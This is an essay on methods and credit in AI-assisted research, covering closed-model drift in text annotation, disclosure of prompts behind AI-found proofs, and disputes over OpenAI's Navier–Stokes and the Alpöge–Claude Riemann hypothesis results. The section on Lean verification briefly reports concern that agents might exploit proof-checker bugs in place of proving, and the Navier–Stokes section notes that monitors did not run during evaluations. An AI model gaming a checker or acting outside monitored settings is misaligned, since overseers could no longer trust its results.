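An unannounced change to a closed model can easily mislead its users. A hypothetical researcher wants to know whether newspapers attack politicians personally more or less than they used to. She collects 1,000 articles from 2025 and 1,000 from 2026. Exactly 200 articles from each year contain a personal attack, though she doesn't know that. At the end of each year, she labels that year's articles with a closed model, using the same model name and the same prompt both times.

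The model's *sensitivity* is the share of articles with an attack that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of articles without an attack that it does not flag. The provider updates the model between the two sessions without telling anyone.

| | 2025, before the update | 2026, after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 95% | 98% |
| Articles with an attack that the model flags | 180 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
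| Articles without an attack that the model flags | 40 of 800 | 16 of 800 |
| Total flagged | 220 | 176 |

Personal attacks seem to have fallen by a fifth, although they are as common as before. The usual test for a difference between two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.014, so the fall is statistically significant and she would probably publish it. The update raises the number of articles the model labels correctly from 940 to 944, so the provider may honestly regard it as an improvement, and someone who checked only accuracy would see no cause for concern.

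If she knows the model's error rates, she can correct for them. Let p be the true share of articles with an attack, and f the share that the model flags. Then

f = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity),

and rearranging this gives

p = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For 2025 this gives (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.17 / 0.85 = 20%, which is correct. With the new error rates, it also gives 0.156 / 0.78 = 20% for 2026. But she measured the error rates in 2025 and has no reason to think they have changed. If she uses the 2025 rates, she gets 0.126 / 0.85 = 14.8% for 2026. Attacks then seem to have fallen by about a quarter, so her correction has made the false finding larger.

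Validating the model once, at the start of a project, is therefore not enough. The researcher could label a new sample by hand in 2026, but it would have to be large. A random sample of 500 articles would contain about 100 with an attack, barely enough to detect a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80%.

Running the 2025 articles through the model again would be much cheaper. If it now flags 176 of them, she knows that the model has changed, because the articles are the same. She could also label both years in a single session, so that the same errors affect both. This would protect her comparison, but it wouldn't help anyone who wanted to repeat the study in 2030. An open-weight model on her own computer, with the original error rates, would have flagged about 220 articles in each year, which overstates the number of attacks but correctly shows no change.

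### When a closed model is a reasonable choice

Many research questions are about the closed models that people use. If you want to know whether ChatGPT gives women worse career advice than men, you will learn very little from an experiment on another model. *AI and Research Methods* (2026), a survey of how political scientists use language models, lists studying the models themselves as one of six main applications.

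Michaelov and colleagues accept that researchers who study AI's effects on people should generally use the systems that people use, and say that this is why they chose them. They also accept closed models in studies of possible harms, because a single documented case can matter even if the next version behaves differently. This seems right, as long as researchers limit their claims to the product and period they tested. For example, a study might find that ChatGPT gave women worse career advice in March 2026, and that finding could remain true after the model changed. To claim that language models in general do this, researchers would need to test several models and have some reason to expect the pattern to last.

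Another reply is that some tasks need the strongest model, which is often closed. Michaelov and colleagues answer that reported performance alone is not a good reason to choose a closed model, because outsiders cannot reliably compare it with open ones. This is a fair answer to researchers who picked a model from a leaderboard, but it is weak when they have tested both kinds on their own material. If a closed model correctly labels 95% of 500 hand-labelled articles and the best open model labels 80% correctly, the researcher has good evidence that the closed model will make fewer mistakes on that material at that time, and choosing the open model on principle would add errors to the study. Requiring a justification is useful because researchers then have to run the comparison, and some will find that the open model is good enough.

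Cost is a more ordinary reason to use a closed model, since running a large open-weight model takes equipment and skills that many departments don't have. Michaelov and colleagues are unsympathetic because an unreliable inference isn't worth much, even if it was cheap. They point to public services in the United States and Europe that give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open models. For a small project, the best alternative may be labelling by hand. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that this can still be cheaper and more efficient than using a model once researchers count the time they spend on training and refining prompts.

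### What open weights do not fix

A model that stays the same can still be consistently wrong. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that the many choices researchers make when labeling texts with a language model, including which model and prompt to use, can bias the results while the method still looks rigorous. This can happen by accident, or because a researcher tries many combinations and keeps the one that gives a statistically significant result.

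In the newspaper example, the totals of 220 and 176 could have come from giving two prompts to the same downloaded model. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) uses the term "prompt cherry-picking" for choosing selectively among such prompts. It proposes that researchers write several prompts with the same meaning, measure how stable the labels are across them, and use the majority label. That should reduce noise from wording, but it can't help if every prompt misses the same articles.

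Releasing a model's weights doesn't reveal its training data. If a paper claims that a model can solve problems it has never seen, an open-weight model with secret training data is hardly better than a closed one. Michaelov and colleagues therefore recommend choosing models with as much public information as possible, such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, whose developers also released the data and training code.

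Open weights make it much easier to find out that an inference is unsound, though they do not make it sound. A sceptic who has the weights can try ten other prompts and see whether the finding holds. If the provider of a closed model has retired it, the sceptic has to use a different one, and the original researchers can attribute any different result to the change of model.

### What the critics ask authors to report

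Michaelov and colleagues turn their argument into a checklist with three questions:

1. Do the paper's main claims depend on a model's behaviour generalising beyond the runs that the authors observed? If they used the model only to produce solutions that they checked in another way, or claim only that something happened once, the other questions don't apply.
2. Can readers identify the system, rely on it to stay the same, and use an identical copy? For a model that is available only through a chat window or an API, the answer will generally be no, and the authors then need a strong justification.
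3. Is enough information about the model available to support this particular claim?

Authors who use a closed model should at least report its approximate version and the dates on which they ran it, as the JAMA Network already requires. Those who use an open-weight model should say where and when they downloaded it, describe their hardware and software, and share their code if they can. Michaelov and colleagues would let reviewers reject a paper that fails to justify its inferences from a closed model. This is stricter than any existing policy they found. The only relevant rule they knew of came from ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to language-technology conferences and advises reviewers not to ask authors to compare their work with closed models. Anna Rogers proposed a similar principle in a 2023 article, which Willison summarised in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*.

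Reporting a version and a date helps only modestly, mainly by showing readers when they should not expect the same behaviour. Authors could do better by also reporting evidence that the model stayed the same during the study. Checking an endpoint every hour with the letter "x" would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many providers, return the probabilities this check needs. The 2026 method from Chauvin's group needs only the text of the replies. It looks for prompts where two first words are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change to the model changes which one is more likely. Neither method shows whether a change affected the labels, so authors would still have to rerun some of their own texts.

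Standard reporting has wide support in the behavioural sciences. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) has 81 authors, including Spirling and two of the psychologists who had warned against proprietary models. Researchers can probably agree more easily on how to report a closed model than on when to avoid one.

A justification can be short. The researcher in the example could write that she used a certain version of a closed model from 3 to 5 March because it labelled 95% of 500 hand-labelled articles correctly, while the best open model she tried got 80% right. She could add that she labelled both years' articles together, that rerunning 200 of them at the end gave the same labels, and that anyone can download her prompts and labels. If the provider gave her free credits, she should mention that.

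## Does a proof that checks out still need an account of how it was found?

Mathematicians can mostly ignore the demand for a justification, because a reader who has a complete proof doesn't need the model that produced it. But a company that publishes a correct proof may still have a duty to disclose the prompts and failed attempts behind it.

Peter Woit, who blogs from Columbia University's mathematics department, wrote *A Modest Proposal* (2026) the day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. He argues that mathematicians should adopt a version of the ethical standards of experimental science. Anyone who uses AI agents to get a result would have to publish a detailed explanation of how they used them, even if the proof is formal.

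Experimental scientists describe their methods partly so that others can repeat the experiment. Woit accepts that this matters less in mathematics, where people check the proof instead. He still wants an account of how the proof was found, mainly because scientists also read a methods section to learn the method, which they can then improve or apply elsewhere. He also thinks a record of what the agents were told, and when, would help settle who was first. It would also help editors decide what is worth publishing, because they could treat a result that came from the prompt "solve problem X" differently from one that needed original human work.

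His readers raised a good objection in the comments. Andrew pointed out that a proof a computer can verify is already more reproducible than most mathematical research, and that nobody asks people for the history of their ideas. A mathematician might say that the answer came to them suddenly after years of thinking about the problem, which would be an acceptable explanation but would help nobody. Michael Bussmann asked why mathematicians should demand more of a language model than of each other.

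Woit replied that his proposal was not about reproducibility, and the objection does seem to miss his main reason. Other people can reuse a prompt, whereas knowing that a mathematician had an idea while putting the bins out wouldn't help them have ideas of their own. A company can also save its prompts and the model's output, while people can't produce a record of their own thinking. And mathematicians do ask each other where their ideas come from, at seminars and over lunch, but nobody outside the company can question an unreleased model.

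Woit's proposal is weaker when the model is unreleased, because readers can't ask the model themselves. An account of how the proof was found would still show how much help the model had. This matters because companies publish theorems partly to show what their models can do, and a proof checker can't test that empirical claim. One of Woit's readers suspected that OpenAI withholds its prompts to avoid admitting that people guided the model. This is speculation, but OpenAI could easily refute it by publishing the prompts. So even someone who agrees with Andrew about theorems should want a methods section from a company that uses a theorem to advertise its model.

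### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration about AI companies. Tao (2026) explained in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the declaration grew out of a week of discussions among the medallists, and regretted that they lacked time to consult as widely as the drafters of the Leiden Declaration had. Terence Tao's signature was notable because he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*).

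The medallists object to companies using open problems as benchmarks. In their view, mathematicians care about famous problems mainly because solving one usually takes a new idea, which others then simplify, teach and use elsewhere. Solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, so producing true-or-false answers as fast as possible may come at the expense of understanding. They also complain that companies announce some solutions too hastily to write them up properly, identify what is new or cite earlier work, according to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. They say this has caused serious problems of attribution and plagiarism.

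Woit wants to know how a company got its proof, while the medallists want people to understand why the theorem is true and what ideas the proof contains. A company could publish every prompt behind a proof that nobody understands, and a mathematician could clearly explain a proof whose origin remains secret.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, and even as a proof. No individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, for example, which took decades and fills thousands of pages. Nguyen expects that it may take a village of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, and doesn't think this is necessarily a problem.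 He may be right, but unlike the people who classified the finite simple groups, these mathematicians would be working on whatever his employer and its competitors chose to release rather than on their own project, and he doesn't say who would pay them.

Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the declaration, including that mathematics faces a crisis, but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that end, to those who want to understand and see problems as the means. He thinks both are good for mathematics and worried that the declaration would tell a large fraction of mathematicians, including himself, that their temperament was wrong. He also wanted to avoid a bitter split in the profession.

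This is a fair criticism of the declaration, but it doesn't weaken the case for explaining a proof. Someone who mainly wants to solve the next problem has at least as much use for the methods that solved the last one.

Gowers also disclosed his ties to OpenAI. He has contacts in its mathematics group, gets early access to some models (typically a few days before release) and uses the company's Pro models for free, but OpenAI has never paid him. His disclosure was one sentence in a blog post, and it included access conditions that the journals' rules on AI don't require researchers to report.

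### What the Advisory Group asked companies to do

OpenAI responded to the declaration by approaching several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they decided to form an independent group instead and invited others to join. The Institute for Advanced Study hosts the group, which is called the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Gowers, Ravi Vakil, the physicist Edward Witten and Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist.

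Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, wrote that the group's members receive no money and have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. He admitted that companies could ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity. But nearly 8,000 people had by then endorsed a declaration calling on the companies to address these problems, and he thought it would be hypocritical to refuse when one of the companies asked how. A commenter, Jerome Buzzi, replied that the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had been at all interested.

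OpenAI had announced that an internal model had produced a large number of significant results, and it wanted advice on how to release them. AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received over 600 replies. On 29 September it published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that the wider scientific community cannot use.

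The rest of the document is for companies that carry on anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, the group wants the usual procedure: a preprint, peer review and talks. If nobody understands it yet, the company should do the following:

- **Citations:** search the literature for ideas related to those in the proof, and cite whoever introduced them, even if the model found them independently.
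- **Writing:** have a model rewrite each proof in the style of a normal paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements.
- **Storage:** deposit the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, where each has a permanent identifier and readers can see later changes.
- **Method:** publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost of the computing, for every result.
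- **Formal proof:** formalize the proof as far as possible, and say clearly how much is still informal.
- **Selection:** explain how AI came to be used on each problem. For a large release, also explain how the company chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

The company should then help pay for the work of understanding the results, which answers the question Nguyen left open. AGMAI wants nonprofit institutions that already know how to distribute grants to choose who gets the money, rather than the companies or AGMAI itself.

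The request about selection is probably the most useful one for outsiders. If a company announces 100 solved problems, readers will judge the model very differently depending on whether the model attempted 120 or 12,000. A mathematician who solves a problem has no duty to list every problem they gave up on, but mathematicians don't usually market themselves as a general problem-solving service.

The group wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible, which is in some tension with its call for a thorough literature search and a readable paper, and with the medallists' recent complaint about haste. The support for the recommendations is also hard to interpret. AGMAI reports "a clear plurality of respondents" in favour, which could be less than half, and the respondents were self-selected. The survey was about one unusual situation, OpenAI's announcement of results without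 details.

The request in the preamble deserves attention because it would fix the weakness in Woit's proposal. If companies tested advanced problems only on models that others can use, other mathematicians could try a published prompt themselves.

### What OpenAI released in October

OpenAI published its results on 6 October, a week after the recommendations. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Measured against the recommendations, the release looks like this:

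| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| Prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for every result | Both, for ten results |
| Time and estimated cost for every result | An average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Complete formal proofs for 42% |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems attempted in total |
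| A repository that no AI company controls | A GitHub repository under OpenAI's own name |

The missing prompts are the hardest part to excuse. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to Torres's summary of a Quanta Magazine report, so publishing them all should have taken very little work. OpenAI could argue that ten examples are enough if it had used the same procedure every time, but it didn't. Its most celebrated result concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which the Riemann hypothesis places on the line where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians had been unable to rule out zeros arbitrarily close to the edge of the strip between 0 and 1, and OpenAI's model proved that there are none with real part above 7/8. OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure, so readers can learn nothing about it from the average of three hours.

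The figure of 4,000 attempts is more helpful because it shows that the model made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried and fully solved about 6%. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had given a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. The earlier problems may have been much easier, which is why AGMAI wanted companies to explain how they choose problems.

Most of the results had no complete formal proof, so it was still uncertain whether their proofs were correct. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in general matched the advertised theorems, though the one about the zeta function is only nine lines long and leaves little room for error. The proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in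 fractions relies on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed. A specialist deciding which of 722 papers to read first would benefit from knowing how the model found each proof and how hard anyone had tried to find errors in it.

The Association for Human Mathematics, which a group of mathematicians had launched in September, rejected the whole release. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) says that mathematicians had not asked for this work, that OpenAI had ignored the central premise of the Advisory Group's advice, and that publishing over 700 files at once was "a demonstration of power" and not of scholarship. The association urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

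The charge that OpenAI ignored the advice is only partly fair. OpenAI already had results when it asked what to do with them, and the group's first principle was that companies should release significant results as soon as possible. Keeping the results secret would not have undone the testing. But OpenAI did ignore the recommendation to publish the prompts for every result, which would have taken almost no effort.

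The Association's view that the release did not advance mathematics is also hard to accept. Alex Kontorovich, chair of the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", according to The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026). By the time Leech and colleagues wrote about the zeta function result, other mathematicians had already begun to build on it, which they could do without the prompts because they had the proof.

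### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he released on 20 November, separates checking from understanding more completely than any earlier result. He released the code with only a short statement. He said that a written version would have been huge and unreadable, and that he thought posting one would be inappropriate.

Alpöge says he was trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and that he guided Claude to the right version of the real problem. Claude then proposed the step he expected to astonish other mathematicians, and took the argument into a part of number theory that he says he has not mastered. He acknowledged that he was presenting a complete argument before he understood the mathematics around it, and promised to learn it, give talks about it and write it up properly.

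The checking was extraordinarily thorough. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers established four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
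3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools confirmed this.
4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers accepted it, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Those last two checkers exist because of a problem that AI had made worse. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Joachim Breitner, who created one of the two checkers, has not seen an agent try this without being told to. Still, unreliable checkers would give readers a good reason to ask where a proof came from before trusting it. Better checkers remove that reason, so Andrew's argument is stronger now than it was in September.

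Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof himself by compiling all 175,187 files on the university's computers. He found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and he published his scripts in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) so that anyone can repeat the check.

Understanding the proof is going much more slowly. Rubinstein has also used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a guide to it in the style of ordinary number theory. The second draft was 265 pages and still rested on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

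On the day of the announcement, the Association for Human Mathematics wrote in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human could reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof or to understand it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The Lean community had answered the complaint about certainty by the following afternoon. The complaint about understanding was accurate, and Alpöge had said much the same himself.

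The mathematician Brian Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theory blog, asks whether Alpöge should have thrown it away instead. Persiflage thinks Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Alpöge discovered the proof more literally than mathematicians usually mean, like someone who finds the right book in an infinite library, and now everyone can try to read it.

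Persiflage is surely right that publishing the proof was better than keeping it secret. But after a reader criticised the comparison with a library, Persiflage agreed that it made Alpöge sound too passive, and admitted to not knowing how to judge the achievement. Persiflage also could not say how much of Alpöge's success with AI came from skill and how much from better models and more computing power. Woit's methods section would help to settle this. If it was mostly skill, Alpöge deserves a lot of credit and other mathematicians could learn from it. If it was mostly computing power, other mathematicians would need money for more of it to get similar results.

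Alpöge provided some history, including a dated timeline of the main steps, but Claude compiled it. He warned that where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing a summary that might make no sense. An author who is asked how a proof was found may therefore be unable to say. It would be better to ask for the raw prompts and replies than for an account of them.

Readers also have no way to check such a story. Alpöge's statement put the length of the written version at more than 250,000 pages, which Torres reported as Alpöge's explanation for releasing only code. *Hypothèse de Riemann* (Adrien, 2026) reports that he later admitted he had been joking about the length. Several independent programs had checked 17 million lines of code, but nobody had checked the page count, and on 4 December a picture caption in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw,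 2026) still gave it as the length of the proof.

Alpöge's timeline, however, contains some evidence against Woit. It begins on 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release, and Alpöge praises an OpenAI argument in which he recognised a weaker form of the method he needed. He seems to have learned this from the mathematics, and OpenAI's prompts would probably not have helped him.

The Riemann hypothesis is also one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but said that the journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. It conceded that it wrote the prize rules when formal verification was far less developed, but it stands by the principles behind them,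 which concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

The last phrase matters because a proof can now be accepted without being understood. The Lean community said within a day that it was fully confident in this one. If acceptance were enough, Alpöge would already have a strong claim to the money. The institute evidently wants mathematicians to accept the proof because they understand it, and reaching that understanding could take years.

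The institute does not ask for prompts or transcripts, and it could get the understanding it wants from a clear exposition by someone uninvolved in the discovery. But its rules also cover how to assign credit, and an exposition will not show how much of the proof came from Alpöge and how much from Claude. Forshaw quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that "we haven't decided." If the institute wants to know who did what, it will have to rely on Alpöge's memory and any records he and Anthropic have kept.

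## Who was first when the company also holds the researcher's drafts?

Researchers who use an AI system to write up unpublished work give its provider a copy of their ideas. This usually has no consequences. But if the provider then announces a result in the same area, the researchers may wonder whether their drafts contributed to it, and the provider holds most of the evidence.

This situation arose with the fluid results of September 2026. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on their results for about a year and had put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in less than a week.

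### What each side proved

Mathematicians say a fluid *blows up* when it develops a singularity. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that this can happen in the frictionless Euler equations when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. OpenAI proved that it can happen in the Euler equations without an outside force, and in the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth outside force.

Only the Navier–Stokes result answers the Millennium Prize Problem. The official problem has four versions, A to D, and C and D allow an outside force (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*). Most experts leave the force out when they write down the problem because they assume it makes no difference, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose approach both sides used, had realised that the force might matter.

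The two sides disagree about how OpenAI got its result, but hardly about who proved what first, because the theorems are different. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force. The pair don't claim to have solved Navier–Stokes, although Quanta Magazine reported that they have an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version.

### The events in order

Much of the dispute concerns private calls and messages, so the table shows whose account each event comes from.

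| Date | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| About a year earlier | Buckmaster and Alpöge begin their project, and put their drafts into Codex throughout | Buckmaster |
| 15 August | They prove that the Euler equations can blow up with a smooth force | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean and start turning it into something readable | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model | OpenAI |
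| 1 September | OpenAI's staff hear that someone has solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and set the new model to work on all the open ones | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean version; Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics team, talks to Buckmaster | Both sides, who disagree about what Bubeck said |
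| 7 September, 11:58 p.m. in New York | Buckmaster posts the pair's results and a statement about the calls | Public |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof, and Bubeck gives his own account | Public |

### Buckmaster's account

Buckmaster says an OpenAI model proved the Navier–Stokes result by the route he and Alpöge had quietly chosen, and that OpenAI sent the first prompt only after hearing about their work. He found the choice of route suspicious because he knew of hardly anyone else using it.

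He therefore asked whether the model had trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them. *The Navier-Stokes Week*, eChai Ventures' collection of posts from both sides, reproduces his account of the reply. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but when he asked again about training, he "did not get an answer."

Buckmaster says OpenAI made him two proposals. Under the first, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes result the next day. Under the second, Buckmaster alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found the result. He says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge "removed from authorship", and complained that Alpöge worked at Anthropic, OpenAI's biggest competitor. Buckmaster declined both proposals. He says that when he said he might go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

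The pair had planned to spend longer on their papers, but felt they had to hurry once OpenAI had heard of their progress. Quanta Magazine reported that Buckmaster apologised for one of the three papers, saying it "can only be described as AI slop". Even if OpenAI never used their drafts, the race left other mathematicians with a worse explanation of an important result.

Buckmaster wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether it had used the pair's data, and was "not accusing anyone of anything." Many people who shared his statement on social media left out these caveats.

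### How OpenAI says it found the proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the work as follows:

1. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of each open Millennium Prize Problem to separate groups of AI agents. For Navier–Stokes, some groups got versions A and B, and others got C and D. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
2. The staff also set some easier problems, including the Euler equations without a force. Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours.
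3. This made Navier–Stokes look like the most promising of the big problems. The staff moved agents to it from the others and gave them the Euler proof. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model when one became available.
4. The staff used Codex to gather the most useful ideas from each group of agents and passed them to other groups. One of the groups that received this help, with about 10,000 agents working at once, found the proof.

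Over the 88 hours, the agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text). GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it became public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it says it "cannot rule out that de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. De-identified data is data stripped of names and other details that identify the user.

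### Bubeck's denial and apology

TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* summarises the account Bubeck posted on X on 8 September. He says he first contacted Alpöge to coordinate their announcements, because he believed Alpöge and Buckmaster had also solved Navier–Stokes. In his message, he offered to share everything, including the prompts, and said all the academic accolades should go to them. He learned only on the call that they had solved the Euler problem instead.

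They then discussed other arrangements, including making Buckmaster the lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof. Bubeck admits saying that "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee", because he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He says he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge as an author of Alpöge's own work.

Bubeck says that in his remark about Buckmaster's career, he was asking why anyone would risk their career over unfounded accusations. He apologised for "this extremely poor choice of words" and says he retracted it immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him within half an hour, writing that everyone on the team had acted with "integrity and generosity".

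### Where the accounts really conflict

Bubeck and Buckmaster disagree less about authorship than the headlines suggested. Bubeck denies trying to remove Alpöge from Buckmaster and Alpöge's own work. But Buckmaster links the remark to the proposed Navier–Stokes paper, which would have presented OpenAI's proof, and Bubeck admits that he did not want Alpöge on that paper.

Bubeck's reason for this is not very good. He says he also wanted to let the pair use OpenAI's internal model and did not know how to handle giving an Anthropic employee access. That is an understandable reason to restrict access to the model, but it has no bearing on who deserves credit for a theorem. Neither Buckmaster nor Alpöge had worked on OpenAI's proof or seen it, so by ordinary standards neither was yet an author. If Buckmaster could have earned authorship by rewriting the proof, so could Alpöge.

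The pair also had some connection to the AI companies. Buckmaster calls the project a personal collaboration with no involvement from either employer, but Bubeck says they admitted using internal Anthropic models on their Euler proof. If so, they too had help that other mathematicians could not get.

Buckmaster and Bubeck also disagree about how much people contributed to OpenAI's proof. Bubeck told Alpöge in a message that the model had needed "very little human input", and Buckmaster says this turned out to be untrue. OpenAI's published account largely supports Buckmaster. The company's staff chose the problems, decided when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, supplied the Euler proof, and arranged for ideas to pass between groups. Bubeck replies that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. Both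 accounts could be true, but "very little human input" is a misleading description of a project that people managed for several days.

Nobody disputes that rumours prompted OpenAI to start work. Altman wrote that people online were saying Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium Prize Problem, and "we were curious if ours could do it too". The rumours were false, but they led OpenAI to solve one. Their origin is less clear. According to eChai Ventures, Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research organisation Epoch AI, tried to trace them and wrote that the people at OpenAI spreading them could not name a source outside the company.

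Hearing that someone has solved a problem is useful even if you learn nothing about the proof, because you know the effort might pay off. Mathematicians have always been able to use such gossip, and working on a famous problem because somebody else might be close is not misconduct. But the contest was very unequal, because two mathematicians were trying to make their proof readable while a company spent millions of dollars on the next step.

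### Three ways a draft could reach a model

"OpenAI used their data" could mean that an employee read the drafts, that an agent retrieved them while working on the problem, or that the model learned something from them in training. Each of these would leave different evidence.

| Route | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would rule it out | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads the drafts | A log showing that an employee opened the sessions | Complete access logs that an outsider has examined | It did not happen |
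| An agent retrieves the drafts | A record of an agent fetching a session or repeating text from one | Complete logs of everything the agents read | It did not happen |
| Training absorbs the drafts | A record that the sessions were in the training data | Records showing that OpenAI excluded the sessions from all training data for the model | Unlikely, but OpenAI cannot rule it out |

**A person reads the drafts.** According to TNW, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts. Access logs could support this, but they would not show whether someone had heard about the pair's method from a friend. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote that OpenAI had its AI pursue a path based partly on rumours of a strategy that might work, but he thought it unfair to suggest that the company had trained on the pair's sessions.

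OpenAI has a good explanation for why its agents tried an outside force. If it gave them all four official versions of the problem, some would have got a version with a force even if nobody at OpenAI had heard of Buckmaster. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI concentrated on forcing only after learning about the pair's work. The original prompts, with their dates, could show who is right, and Woit asked for them in *A Modest Proposal*.

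**An agent could have retrieved the drafts.** This is unlikely, because Brown wrote that the model ran on computers with heightened security and no live access to the web, and a stored copy of the internet should not contain anyone's private Codex sessions. But Brown also said that OpenAI's monitors used to run only on deployed models, not during evaluations, and TNW notes that no monitor caught an earlier incident involving a German wiki. The absence of an alarm is therefore weaker evidence than the logs. OpenAI has millions of messages between the agents and could let an outsider search them for distinctive phrases from the pair's drafts.

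**Training absorbs the drafts.** This is much harder to investigate. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that training slightly adjusts a model's weights and leaves no copies of the texts in it. So nobody can search the model for Buckmaster's draft. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* points out that researchers have methods that can sometimes detect whether a particular document was in the training data. But outsiders cannot try them on an unreleased model.

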